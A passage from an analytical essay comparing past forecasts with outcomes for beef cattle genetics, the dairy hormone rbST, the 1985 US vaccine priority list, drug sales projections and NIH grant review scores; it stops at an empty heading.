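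The best figures on adoption come from a survey of 639 cattle producers by Sloane and Walker (2023), in *MLA Genetics Insights*. Among those who breed bulls for sale, 70% used DNA products, compared with 13% of commercial producers. The 13% may understate the reach of DNA testing, because a commercial producer can benefit from it by buying a bull whose breeder has paid for it. Of the commercial producers, 59% said they used BREEDPLAN breeding values, well above the 35% in the forecast. But BREEDPLAN dates from 1985, and the survey can't show how many of them use it because of the center. Adoption in the north is less clear. Menchon, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of adoption of genetic tools in the northern Australia beef industry*, cite a 2015 report in which only 22% of commercial producers there relied on genetic information. Sloane and Walker, however, found that 51% of commercial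 producers with tropical breeds, which dominate in the north, used BREEDPLAN values.

Measured genetic progress also differs between the two regions. Banks, Brown and colleagues, in *Genetic Trends in Australian Beef Cattle and Sheep Populations, and Their Impact*, calculate that the value of southern breeds rose by A$4.58 per mated cow per year in 2000–2005 and by A$9.46 in 2019–2023. Part of that acceleration came before the new DNA method, so the center can't take credit for all of it. In northern breeds, the yearly gain rose only from A$0.75 to A$0.83. In the most likely case of the 2012 recalculation, the north received 46% of Australia's benefits from genetics. That part of the recalculation now looks much too optimistic, although the northern figures leave out bulls that ranchers breed from recorded sires. Banks and colleagues also mention a return of about 33 to 1 on all investment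 in genetic improvement, but they don't show the calculation or subtract the gains that would have happened without the research.

The decision to fund the center has held up much better than the forecast. Benefits far exceeded costs in every 2012 scenario, and even the Impact Tool, with its short horizon, gave a ratio of almost 3 to 1. In the worst case, the extra money still returned about 5 to 1 over the smaller program that would have replaced the center. But the center also had to compete for its funding, and the government picked only 14 bids from 80 initial proposals. A ratio of 9 would have justified the spending as well as a ratio of 20 did, but a bid with the lower ratio might have lost to the same rivals.

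## A milk-boosting hormone for cows: predicted and actual use

Recombinant bovine somatotropin (rbST) is a genetically engineered growth hormone that makes dairy cows give more milk. The natural hormone has the same effect, but a day's dose for one cow takes the pituitary glands of 25 others, according to Butler and Henriques in *Adoption and Diffusion of Biotechnology*. In the late 1970s the Cornell animal scientist Dale Bauman moved the gene into bacteria, which could make the hormone cheaply. Monsanto won US approval for its version in November 1993 and began selling it in February 1994. By then economists had spent ten years forecasting how many farmers would use it. They asked farmers directly, whereas the 35% adoption rate in the beef cattle forecast was an assumption.

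### Asking farmers about a product they could not buy

Kinnucan, Hatch and colleagues (1990) describe a typical survey in *Scale Neutrality of Bovine Somatotropin*. In October 1984 they wrote to 1,000 dairy farmers in four southeastern states, and 32% replied. The farmers read that the hormone would cost about 17 cents per cow per day and bring in between 43 cents and $1.29 after feed costs. Even the lowest return was two and a half times the cost. The farmers then said whether and when they would start using the hormone.

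Zepeda argued in *Predicting Bovine Somatotropin Use by California Dairy Farmers* that such figures were optimistic and the response rates low. By then, other researchers were assuming a cost of 20 to 50 cents and 9% to 12% more milk, whereas increases of up to 40% had been mentioned in the early surveys. Zepeda used a 1987 telephone survey of 153 California producers, which had a response rate of 86%. The interviewers gave no information about the product. 8% of the producers said they would use it at once, 34% would wait first, 29% would not use it, 8% didn't know, and 21% had never heard of it.

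To get from answers to a forecast, economists fitted models that relate a farmer's answer to herd size, age, education and so on. In Zepeda's model, an otherwise average producer with 1,000 cows had a 24% chance of being an immediate user, and one with 100 cows had a 1% chance. About 44% of producers were potential users, now or later. For the path over time, many early studies used an S-shaped curve, which Dobson (1996), in *The BST Case*, gives as

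$$P = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of farmers using the product after $t$ years, $K$ is the ceiling, $b$ sets the speed and $a$ sets the starting point. Before a product is on sale, there are no sales to fit the curve to, so $K$ has to come from survey answers or judgment. As long as $b$ is positive, $P$ can only rise, so the curve doesn't account for farmers who try a product and stop.

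In the forecasts that Butler and Henriques summarize, early adopters made up between 8% and 41% of farmers, and the share who would adopt eventually was anywhere between 33% and 92%. *The Adoption and Disadoption of Recombinant Bovine Somatotropin* (An, 2008) mentions a forecast of 98%.

Farmers became less keen on rbST as they learned more about it. According to Dobson, surveys in major dairy states in 1984 suggested that 61% to 77% of farmers would adopt it, but surveys from 1986 to 1988 suggested only 42% to 62%. Butler asked a panel of California producers the same question every year. The share who planned to use rbST, at once or later, fell from 55% in 1988 to 30% in 1993, while the share who ruled it out rose from 27% to 62%. Butler reports in *rBST* that the producers worried about consumers' reactions, a milk surplus that would push prices down, and cows "burning out".

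### What farmers did

| Place | Date | Farms using rbST |
|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1995 | about 10% |
| United States | 2000 and 2005 | 17% |
| Wisconsin | 1995 | 7% |
| Wisconsin | 1999 | 15% |
| Wisconsin | 2001 | 16% |
| New York | about a year after release | 33–39% |
| California | 1994 | 18% |
| California | 1997/98 | 28% |

The forecasts for early adopters were reasonable, but they covered such a wide range that most outcomes would have fallen within it. Wisconsin's result still fell outside. The long-run forecasts were much too high. National use leveled off at 17%, about half the lowest forecast of eventual adoption.

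The studies that make New York look like an exception covered unusually large farms. *The Empirical Impact of Bovine Somatotropin* (Stefanides and Tauer, 1998) used data from a farm-records program whose members averaged 160 cows, compared with a state average of 70. In Wisconsin, about a third of the increase in the percentage of farms using rbST from 1995 to 1999 came from non-users leaving dairy farming, according to *Use and Implications of Bovine Somatotropin for the Wisconsin Dairy Sector* (Barham, Jackson-Smith and Moon, 2001). The number of users fell between 1999 and 2001, according to Farm and Dairy's *BST use leveling off in Wisconsin*. Barham and colleagues had just projected that about 25% of Wisconsin farms would be using rbST in 2003, so forecasting was still difficult even with five years of sales data.

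Economists were wrong about how widely rbST would be used but largely right about which farmers would use it. Kinnucan and colleagues expected large farms to adopt it first, and Zepeda expected the same of farmers who had large herds or were younger and better educated. In Wisconsin in 1999, 75% of farms with more than 200 cows used rbST, compared with 5% of farms with fewer than 50.

The effect on the milk supply was also smaller than predicted. In 1987, analysts at the US Department of Agriculture forecast that rbST would probably raise national production by 6%. Barham, Foltz and colleagues (2002), in *rBST Use Among U.S. Dairy Farmers*, put the actual effect at about 2%. By Monsanto's figures, a third of the country's cows were in herds that received the hormone, but farmers treated only about half the cows in those herds, and a treated cow gave about 10% more milk. An economist at Eli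 Lilly, a would-be competitor, had estimated that the market for the hormone would be $200–300 million a year if 65% of farmers adopted it. Dobson reports that Monsanto's sales were about $100 million in 1995, which did not cover operating costs, let alone the several hundred million dollars spent on development.

### The California forecast of 63%

Klotz, Saha and Butler used the California panel's answers from 1987 to 1990 to predict that 63% of producers would adopt rbST. Few forecasters test their own predictions, but Butler later did so with Henriques. They compared the 63% with a figure of 58.6% and judged the prediction "fairly accurate".

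The 58.6% figure is the output of a second model, not an observed adoption rate. Butler and Henriques took 473 producers from the 1997/98 survey and used herd size, milk per cow, experience, education, computer use and feed additives to sort them into likely users and non-users of rbST. The model classified 277 of them, or 58.6%, as users, but only 228, or 48%, had ever used rbST. Its total was too high because it classified 91 non-users as users and only 42 users as non-users, even though Butler and Henriques had fitted it to data on who had used rbST.

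The comparison shows that much the same characteristics went with willingness to use rbST in the 1980s and with actual use ten years later, but it doesn't test the 63%. That requires the observed shares, which Butler and Henriques also report, for 584 producers. At the time of the survey, 27.7% were using rbST, and another 17.8% had used it and stopped.

| California, 1997/98 | Share of producers | Forecast of 63% as a multiple |
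|---|---|---|
| Classified as users by the second model | 58.6% | 1.1 |
| Had ever used rbST | 45.5% | 1.4 |
| Were using rbST | 27.7% | 2.3 |

Butler and Henriques count everyone who has ever used the product as an adopter, because a farmer may use it only at certain times and come back to it later. Some probably did, but Barham and Foltz's *rBST Adoption in the United States* reports that researchers who interviewed Wisconsin farmers who had quit found little inclination to return. Current use is a better measure for estimating a payoff anyway, because a farmer who quit after one season contributes at most one season's benefit. The forecast was more than double current use.

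The 63% also included a correction for farmers who had too little information about the product to say what they would do. Without the correction, the model predicted 53%, which is closer to the outcome under either definition. The crudest forecast was the best one for current use. In 1993, 30% of the panel said they would use rbST sooner or later, and about 28% of California producers were using it four years later. But farmers tried it sooner than they had predicted. Only 4% had said they would start immediately, yet 23% had tried it within about nine months of its release. Trying rbST required little investment, so a cautious farmer could learn more by treating a few cows than by waiting.

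This near match supports the conclusion of Lesser, Bernard and Billah (1999), in *Methodologies for ex ante projections of adoption rates for agbiotech products*, that surveys of users can give reasonable projections. They add that forecasters also have to consider profits, the quality of management, attitudes to biotechnology and product labels, and that profits are hard to project in advance. But the close survey was done just before the product's release. Anyone deciding in the mid-1980s whether to pay for more research would have had the surveys from 1984, which were the furthest off.

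### More milk without clearly more profit

The hormone did raise milk production on working farms. Stefanides and Tauer followed 211 New York farms from 1993 to 1995 and found that users gained about 1,000 pounds of milk per cow per year, averaged over treated and untreated cows. Farmers who chose the hormone tended to have better herds to begin with, so Stefanides and Tauer replaced each farm's actual choice with its predicted probability of adoption. The extra milk remained after this correction, but they found no measurable gain in profit. The cost of feed, labor, veterinary care and the hormone itself seems to have offset most or all of the added revenue.

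The lack of a measurable gain doesn't prove that there was no gain. An earlier study of New York farms had estimated an extra $120 per cow in the first year, with a margin of error that ran from a small loss to a profit of more than $250. But studies elsewhere also failed to find a clear profit, including one with nationally representative data, and An cites a Wisconsin survey in which 82% of farmers who had stopped using rbST said it was not cost-effective for them. Stefanides and Tauer suggest that others kept using it because a farmer can easily see the extra milk, while the extra profit is hard to pick out among all the changes in costs.

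Forecasts of the profit had ranged from slightly below zero on poorly managed farms to about $250 per cow per year on the best. *A Prospective Assessment of the Impacts of Bovine Somatotropin* (Marion and Wills, 1990) predicted a much smaller economic impact than most other studies had, and warned that the results were extremely sensitive to the assumed milk response, the cost of the hormone, the price of milk, and the speed and extent of adoption. It estimated a profit of $10 for a cow that gave 16,000 pounds of milk a year and responded with 12% more. Another economist, Jarvis, later ran the same model with different prices and a cow that gave 20,000 pounds and responded with 15% more, and got $198. Both cows were realistic, so the forecast depended on how many farms had cows like the second one.

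Those farms stood out in large part because they fed their cows well. The hormone makes a cow draw on her body reserves, so she quickly loses condition unless she always has enough of a well-balanced ration. In Wisconsin, 75% of users had machinery for mixing complete rations, compared with 20% of non-users, and the gap persisted among herds of similar size. In practice the hormone suited farms that already managed their herds intensively, and Wisconsin had few of those. Some people had nonetheless called the technology "size neutral", because the injection works as well on a small farm as on a large one.

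The public controversy also held down use, though nobody has separated its effect from that of low profits. Consumer groups objected to hormones in milk production, and many small farmers feared that a milk surplus would ruin them. Most companies selling fresh milk in Wisconsin labeled it as coming from untreated cows, and some processors made farmers certify in writing that they did not use rbST. Barham, Jackson-Smith and Moon say in the forecasters' defense that the forecasters had not imagined a separate market for milk from untreated cows, and farmers surveyed in 1984 could hardly have imagined it either.

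High forecasts suited both sides of the argument. According to Barham and Foltz, opponents needed them to make their warnings about family farms more alarming, and Monsanto wanted them because they would encourage early sales. They point out that Larson and Kuchler warned as early as 1990 that the product might be much less profitable than people expected, but that possibility rarely came up in the public debate.

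### Farmers who gave it up

An found that by 2005, 29% of the American dairy farms that had ever used rbST had stopped. By 2010, more than two thirds had stopped, and fewer than 10% of dairy farms still used it, according to Capital Press' *Dairymen reject rBST largely on economic grounds* (2013). Use fell most steeply among dairies with more than 1,000 cows, which had adopted it most readily, dropping from about 44% to 16% in five years.

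Retailers had begun to reject milk from treated cows. Some large dairy cooperatives then paid less for it because they had to keep it separate. One Oregon farmer stopped using rbST to avoid extra trucking charges. Many farmers might have accepted such costs if rbST had earned a reliable $200 per cow, but its profit was close to zero, so a small penalty was enough to make them stop.

Fernandez-Cornejo, Alexander and Goodhue argue in *Dynamic Diffusion with Disadoption* that the traditional diffusion model no longer fits when farmers abandon a technology, as some may have done with genetically engineered crops. Payoff estimates have the same problem when they assume adoption stays at its peak, as White's crop example does for ten years. National use of rbST stayed near its peak from 2000 to 2005 but had fallen by more than 40% by 2010.

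## Vaccines: the United States priority list of 1985

People who plan vaccine research can't assume the product works, as economists forecasting the use of rbST could, because most of the vaccines they compare don't exist yet. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, ranked candidate vaccines for 14 diseases in *New Vaccine Development* (1985). It prepared the ranking for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main public funder of vaccine research in the United States. According to the *Preface to Volume I*, NIAID was studying possible vaccines against more than 30 diseases and wanted a better way to decide which ones to speed up.

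### How the model worked

A committee of scientists, doctors, economists and industry leaders ranked the candidates by expected health benefit and by expected net savings in health care. For the health benefit, it needed a common measure for diseases that do very different kinds of harm, and it chose the infant mortality equivalent. Committee members judged how many cases of each condition would be as bad as the death of one infant, and the model used the median of their answers. If $n_i$ is the yearly number of cases of outcome $i$, and $w_i$ is how bad one case is, measured in infant deaths, the total burden of a disease is

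$$D = \sum_i n_i w_i$$

Suppose a disease kills 200 infants a year and puts 50,000 children in the hospital, and the committee members consider 1,000 hospital stays as bad as one infant death. The burden is then 250 infant-death equivalents a year. Deaths at other ages could count for more or less than an infant's, but the ranking stayed almost the same when the committee valued lives at all ages equally, according to the National Academies, the Institute's parent body.

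A vaccine can prevent only part of the burden. Say that 80% of it falls on the group that doctors would vaccinate, 90% of that group gets the vaccine, and the vaccine works 85% of the time. It would then prevent 153 equivalents a year, if it existed. So the committee also had to estimate the probability of success $p$ and the number of years $L$ until the benefits begin. With $f$, $u$ and $e$ for the three percentages and $r$ for the discount rate, the expected benefit is, in outline,

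$$H = \frac{p \cdot D \cdot f \cdot u \cdot e}{(1+r)^L}$$

With a 60% chance of success and a 5% discount rate, the 153 equivalents shrink to 56 if the wait is 10 years and to 35 if it is 20.

Experts had to supply $p$ and $L$, and they didn't always agree. The report's second volume, *New Vaccine Development* (1986), applied the method to developing countries and acknowledged such disagreements. Its ranking of candidates stayed fairly stable when the committee varied the probabilities and the discount rate.

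The savings were the treatment costs that a vaccine would avoid, minus the costs of developing it and vaccinating people. The National Academies' *Economic Aspects of Vaccine Innovation and Manufacturing* reports that the committee expected development to cost $20–30 million per candidate. The Institute of Medicine's *Ranking Vaccines* (2012) cites a 2008 estimate of $500–900 million. Consumer prices only doubled between the two estimates, so the real cost was at least eight times what the committee expected, though the estimates may not cover the same expenses. Part of the increase came from larger trials. Licensing a vaccine now typically takes tens of thousands of volunteers, while a few hundred could be enough in the 1980s.

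### Fourteen candidates, forty years later

In 1991 The American Prospect reported that the Institute had given all 14 vaccines a better-than-even chance of reaching the market by 1995, if someone made the investment. Only two had arrived by then. The Institute checked the whole list in *Vaccines for the 21st Century* (2000), and the table below adds what had happened by 2025. The first five candidates were the committee's top priorities. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a few people, phase II trials are larger, and phase III trials test whether a vaccine prevents disease.

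| Candidate | Status in the 2000 review | First US license, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hepatitis B (recombinant)** | Licensed | 1986 |
| **Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV)** | Phase II | 2023 |
| ***Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib)** | Licensed | 1987 |
| **Influenza (improved vaccine)** | Phase III | 2003 |
| **Chickenpox** | Licensed | 1995 |
| Group B streptococcus | Phase II | None |
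| Parainfluenza | Phase II | None |
| Cytomegalovirus | Phase I | None |
| Rotavirus | Licensed | 1998 |
| Gonorrhea | Basic research | None |
| Hepatitis A | Licensed | 1995 |
| *Coccidioides* (valley fever) | Phase III | None |
| Herpes simplex | Phase II | None |
| Pertussis (acellular) | Licensed | 1991 |

Five of the 14 were on the market by the end of 1995 and six by the time of the review. (The maker of the sixth, a rotavirus vaccine, withdrew it in 1999 because it occasionally caused bowel obstruction in infants. A safer one followed in 2006.) Vaccine researchers told the new committee that a main weakness of the 1985 report was underestimating how long several candidates would take. The committee thought that several were still 15 years away. Even that was optimistic for most of them, since only the RSV and influenza vaccines have succeeded since then.

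Five successes out of 14 is weaker evidence against the estimates than it seems. If every candidate had a 50% chance and the outcomes were independent, five or fewer would succeed about 21% of the time. If each had a 70% chance, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But the outcomes weren't independent, because a wave of lawsuits or a weak market can hold back many vaccines at once. This makes a bad result more likely even when the individual probabilities are right.

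Six candidates still had no licensed vaccine after 40 years, four times as long as the committee had allowed, and this counts more heavily against the forecast. Later data also suggest that better-than-even odds were too high for the list as a whole. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* reports a 39.6% success rate for industry vaccine programs in clinical trials between 2000 and 2020. Companies had won at least one approval in only 12 of 27 disease categories. The committee didn't have these figures in 1985, and some of its candidates had not even reached trials.

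The committee's forecasts were much better for vaccines that were almost finished. It expected the recombinant hepatitis B vaccine, made with genetically engineered cells instead of human blood plasma, to be licensed within a year. The license came in July 1986. The new pertussis vaccine contained purified parts of the whooping cough bacterium instead of whole dead cells, so it had fewer side effects. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the committee predicted that this vaccine could be licensed in three to five years. Licensing took almost seven years for booster doses and more than eleven for infants.

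The ranking was more accurate than the dates. By 2000, three of the top five candidates had succeeded, compared with three of the other nine, a gap that chance could easily produce. By 2025, all of the top five had succeeded, and still only three of the others. Five candidates picked at random would have had about a 3% chance of all being among the eight successes. This is only weak support for the ranking, because success here means a license, which is not the same as a health benefit. The committee also favored candidates that were more likely to succeed, so one would expect some of the easier vaccines to be at the top of the list.

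The ranking also depends partly on the dates, because some vaccines were delayed much more than others. The order of the health benefits would have stayed the same if every vaccine had been late by the same number of years, but hepatitis B arrived on time and RSV arrived 28 years after the 1995 target. At a 5% discount rate, a delay of 28 years removes about three quarters of a vaccine's value. The RSV vaccines are also for older adults and pregnant women, whose antibodies protect their newborns. Infants, the group at highest risk, still had no RSV vaccine of their own in 2025. The committee might well have ranked RSV lower if it had foreseen this.

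The big success was against Hib, a bacterium that was one of the main causes of meningitis in young children. The new vaccines attach sugars from the bacterium's coat to a protein, which helps an infant's immune system respond to them. Before doctors began using these vaccines widely, 40 of every 100,000 American children under five had an invasive Hib infection each year. By the time of the 2000 review, the rate had fallen to 1 per 100,000. There were about 19 million children in that age group, so this meant more than 7,000 fewer cases a year.

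### Why the others took so long

The committee could have foreseen some of the delay with RSV. In the 1960s, researchers had given infants a vaccine made from virus killed with formalin. It made later infections worse, sent more of the youngest children to the hospital, and led to some deaths. Researchers then approached new trials with extreme caution, and in 2000 the Institute of Medicine attributed much of the slow progress to that caution.

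Caution was one problem, and missing knowledge was another. *Formalin-Inactivated Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccine Induces Antibodies to the Fusion Glycoprotein* (Murphy and Walsh, 1988) reports that the old vaccine produced antibodies that attached to the protein the virus uses to fuse with cells, but were poor at preventing the fusion. Researchers needed to know what the protein looks like before it fuses, and they didn't find out until 2013. The vaccines of 2023 contain the protein locked in that shape. Experts in 1985 could not have predicted when the 2013 discovery would come.

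The vaccine against group B streptococcus was a different kind of failure. The bacterium can kill newborns, and the best way to protect them is probably to vaccinate their mothers late in pregnancy. By 2000 the early trials looked promising, but companies showed little interest. Any woman who had the vaccine and then lost her baby might sue, whether or not the vaccine was to blame. According to a survey reported by the National Academies, vaccines already accounted for about 40% of manufacturers' liability claims but only 5 to 15% of their sales. Congress had set up a compensation fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, but it covered only mandatory childhood vaccines. In 2016 Congress extended the program to vaccines recommended in pregnancy. There was still no vaccine in 2025, so liability may not have been the only obstacle.

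Most vaccines also made little money. In 1982 the entire US vaccine industry had sales of only $170 million, and one successful drug could earn more in a year than all vaccines did in several. More than half of the country's vaccine producers stopped production between 1968 and 1977. Hib was an exception. About four million American babies are born each year, nearly all of them see a doctor regularly, and doctors were already giving them other vaccines, so manufacturers could count on a market. They could not count on one for a vaccine against cytomegalovirus, which can damage a fetus. Plotkin, Sepe and Myers name three obstacles to that vaccine in *Institute of Medicine Report*: too little data to convince decision-makers that people needed it, the apparent difficulty of testing whether it worked, and a lack of interest from industry.

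The main difficulty with a gonorrhea vaccine was scientific. Fifteen years after the committee put it on a list of vaccines for accelerated development, researchers were still doing early basic research on various proteins. The valley fever vaccine was formally much further along, in phase III, yet the 2000 committee considered it about as far from being licensed as the gonorrhea vaccine. So the stage a candidate has reached can be a poor guide to how close it is to being licensed.

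### Was the list a forecast?

The 2000 committee defended both its own model and the earlier one. Such models, it wrote, "do not predict which vaccines will be developed within a specific time frame." They compare the cost-effectiveness of vaccines, assuming that developers could finish them in time. On this view, the absence of a gonorrhea vaccine doesn't show that its ranking was wrong, because the ranking only estimated what the vaccine would be worth if it existed.

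This is a poor description of the 1985 model. The Institute of Medicine itself lists the likelihood of success among that model's variables, and NIAID had asked the committee to consider scientific and technical readiness. A funder told that a vaccine has a better than even chance of arriving in ten years will reasonably treat that as a forecast.

A better defense of the forecasts is that they applied only "if someone made the investment." Companies largely declined to invest in a group B streptococcus vaccine, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the committee judged the science correctly. More money might have helped with gonorrhea, but lack of money was probably not the only obstacle between early basic research and a finished product. The condition also makes the forecasts difficult to check, because nobody specified how much investment would be enough.

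The defense fits the model of 2000 better. That model divided the net cost of each vaccine by its health benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year:

$$\text{cost per QALY} = \frac{C_d + C_i - C_c}{Q}$$

Here $C_d$ is the cost of development, $C_i$ the cost of immunization, $C_c$ the cost of the medical care that the vaccine makes unnecessary, and $Q$ the yearly health benefit. Plotkin and colleagues, who reviewed the report for the government's National Vaccine Advisory Committee, objected that it did not consider whether a vaccine was feasible. The report did leave out diseases for which its committee thought a vaccine impossible within 20 years, such as syphilis. But it included treatments for multiple sclerosis, diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, partly to test the model on chronic illness. All three ranked in the top category,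 along with cytomegalovirus, group B streptococcus, influenza and pneumococcal disease. Of these seven, only influenza and pneumococcal disease had new licensed vaccines by 2025.

A ranking like this estimates the value of success, which can be useful as long as the funder also judges how likely success is. A vaccine worth 100 units with a 10% chance of success is a worse bet than one worth 30 units with a 60% chance, but it comes first in a ranking that assumes success. The 2000 committee wanted people to use its model for such bets, and recommended it in the closing chapter of the Institute of Medicine report as a way to think systematically about research investments. The committee also suggested that the model is probably correct if its rankings agree with the informed judgment of health professionals. This is a weak test because similar experts had supplied many of the inputs.

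Even with perfect probabilities, the 1985 list would have ranked vaccines rather than grants. The Institute of Medicine left decision-makers to consider how much their agency could influence a vaccine's development. The recombinant hepatitis B vaccine was a top priority, but it was within a year of being licensed, so accelerated research could do little for it. The 2000 report credits market forces with the development of the Hib vaccine, though public money had paid for much of the basic science behind vaccines in general. So the biggest success on the list may have been one of the candidates that needed NIAID's help least. A group B streptococcus vaccine, which ranked below the top five, might have been a better use of public money because companies didn't want to pay for it.

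### Vaccines missing from the list

Some of the most valuable vaccines since 1985 were not among the 14 candidates. The clearest case is the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. In 1985 the committee knew that hepatitis B could cause liver cancer, but the Institute of Medicine lists HPV among the examples it could add only in 2000. The first HPV vaccine got its US license in 2006, before most of the unfinished 1985 candidates. According to Rethink Priorities' *Vaccine delivery*, the main HPV vaccines are highly effective, though high costs slowed their introduction in poorer countries.

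The committee deliberately left out AIDS. Scientists had only just identified the probable cause, and the committee thought it was too early to compare an AIDS vaccine with more advanced candidates. That was a good decision, since there was still no HIV vaccine 40 years later.

The 1985 list could not have included COVID-19, which didn't exist yet. But the research that made its vaccines possible did exist, and planners could have funded more of it. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the key paper on modifying messenger RNA (mRNA) so that the body tolerates it appeared in 2005 and built on observations going back to the 1960s. The institute argues that mRNA vaccines were held back mainly by a lack of resources rather than a lack of understanding. A list of diseases leaves out techniques that might work against many of them, and the 1985 committee expressly did not consider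 how to divide money between basic science and vaccine development.

More frequent updates would at least have included HPV. The committee had designed its model so that others could add new candidates, and it advised regular reviews of those it had left out. NIAID asked for a new ranking in 1995, and the Institute published it five years later.

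## Medical research: drug sales forecasts and grant reviewers' scores

Fourteen vaccines are too few to tell bad forecasting from bad luck. Researchers have also compared two much larger sets of medical predictions with outcomes: about 1,700 forecasts of drug sales, and reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 research grants. The sales forecasts had hardly any bias on average, but their errors varied enormously. The grant scores can be used to test whether experts can rank projects correctly.

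### Analysts' forecasts of drug sales

Cha, Rifai and Sarraf (2013), of the consulting firm McKinsey, compared stock-market analysts' forecasts for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011 with the drugs' actual peak sales. The median forecast was within 4% of the actual figure, so the analysts had almost no overall tendency to forecast too high or too low. But more than 60% of the forecasts missed by more than 40%, and Fierce Pharma reported that a sizable number were more than 160% too high.

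To see how such a spread affects rankings, suppose that forecasts are as likely to be double the actual sales as half, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a natural-log scale. For 60% of forecasts to miss by more than 40%, the standard deviation has to be about 0.8, which means about a third of forecasts are wrong by a factor of more than 2.2. If the errors are independent and one drug will sell twice as much as another, the forecasts rank the two correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If one will sell ten times as much, the forecasts rank them correctly 98% of the time.

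Correcting for bias wouldn't help here, because the median forecast was already about right. But a correct median doesn't guarantee a correct total. A forecast can be several times too high but at most 100% too low, so overestimates can outweigh underestimates in the total. In the model above, forecasts for a large portfolio would add up to 38% more than actual sales.

Forecasts improved surprisingly slowly once a drug was on the market. They were off by 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch and still 45% six years later. Analysts did no better with follow-on drugs, although they could look at how an earlier drug of the same kind had sold. They tended to underestimate cancer drugs, perhaps because these later won approval for more uses, and to overestimate drugs for the heart and the nervous system. (The peaks are a little uncertain too. A drug launched in 2011 had been on sale for only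 about two years when the study appeared, so its sales may have kept rising.)

### Forecasts by the companies themselves

Drug companies presumably know more about their products than stock-market analysts do. In Austria, a company that wants public insurance to pay for a new drug must forecast how many packages it will sell in the first three years. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues, 2021) compared these forecasts with the number of packages the insurers paid for. It covered 102 drugs for which companies had applied between 2005 and 2014.

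| Drugs | Number | Median forecast as a multiple of actual sales | Forecasts more than double or less than half of actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 102 | 1.33 | 56% |
| In fields with many drugs in development | 72 | 0.98 | 53% |
| In settled fields | 30 | 2.15 | 63% |
| "Me-too" drugs | 62 | 1.04 | 53% |
| More innovative drugs | 40 | 1.84 | 60% |

The share of very bad forecasts was about the same across groups, even though the bias varied a lot. In fields with many drugs in development, the median forecast was almost perfect, but more than half of the forecasts were off by at least a factor of two. (The paper's abstract describes forecasts for innovative drugs as slightly more accurate, but its results show the opposite.) Companies didn't get better at forecasting over the ten years.

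Some of these errors may be deliberate. Kossmeier and colleagues speculate that companies sometimes pick a forecast that suits their negotiations with the insurers. The companies also had to forecast before they knew the insurers' payment terms. Other tests described in the paper found more optimism. In Wales, companies overestimated the sales of 82% of 49 products. Consultants, analysts and a nonprofit made 25 forecasts for 16 new American drugs, which averaged 5.5 times the actual sales.

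In Bulgaria, forecasts of patient numbers tended to be too low in later years. Kostadinov, Raycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Budget Impact Projections in Bulgarian Health Technology Assessment*, followed twelve medicines approved for public funding in 2019. First-year patient numbers were close to the forecasts, but by the fifth year the median medicine had 1.6 times as many patients as forecast. Individual medicines ranged from 2% of the forecast to 21 times the forecast. Cutting every forecast on the basis of the Welsh results would have made the Bulgarian forecasts worse.

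Projected spending accounted for half of the variation in actual spending on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates how well the Bulgarian forecasts separated expensive medicines from cheap ones. Kostadinov and colleagues calculated projected spending from forecast patient numbers and each medicine's observed cost per patient, so a medicine with a very high price would have high projected and actual spending even if the forecast of patient numbers was worthless.

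### What sales leave out

Even a perfect sales forecast would be a poor estimate of a drug's health benefit. *Added Therapeutic Benefit of Top-Selling Brand-name Drugs in Medicare* (2023) examined the 50 top-selling drugs in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Agencies in Canada, France or Germany had rated 49 of them against existing treatments. Of those, 27 offered little or no added benefit, even by each drug's most favorable rating. The 27 drugs had a median of about 387,000 users, compared with 45,000 for the others.

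Sales are a better guide to a drug's benefit in some fields than in others. *Therapeutic Benefit of Top-Selling Oncology Drugs in Medicare* found that, of the 48 top-selling cancer drugs with a rating for added benefit, 39 were rated high.

Sales also don't account for the health lost elsewhere when a health service buys a new drug and has less money for everything else. LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* describes an estimate for England from 2000 to 2020. New drugs cost £75 billion and gave patients 3.75 million extra years of full health, or one year per £20,000. The same money spent on existing services could have given 5 million years, or one per £15,000, so the estimated net loss was 1.25 million years.

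### Grant scores and what the grants produced

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on panels of scientists to score proposals. In the period researchers have studied, up to three reviewers first read each proposal. The panel then dropped 40 to 50% of proposals without discussion, and all its members scored the rest. NIH turned each proposal's average score into a percentile, where 0 is best, and mostly funded proposals in percentile order until the money ran out.

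Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. For each grant, they counted publications over the next five years, citations to those publications through 2013, and patents that built on the work. They left out rejected proposals because funding helps scientists publish, so comparing funded and unfunded proposals would partly measure the effect of the money.

Reviewers' scores might predict success only because panels favor famous scientists. To check this, Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. With these controls, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. It was also associated with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited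 1% and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. Without controls, the differences were 15% for publications and 19% for citations, so the applicant's record did not explain most of the association between scores and future citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and came to a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If one picks a grant from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations at all. (Fang and colleagues also estimate that a more-cited grant would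 have a 58% chance of funding if NIH could afford only the better-scored half. That is hard to square with the 54%, which implies a chance of about 53%.)

They suggested that reviewers could just identify the top 20% of proposals, with the winners then drawn by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for one of its grant programs.

### How both studies can be right

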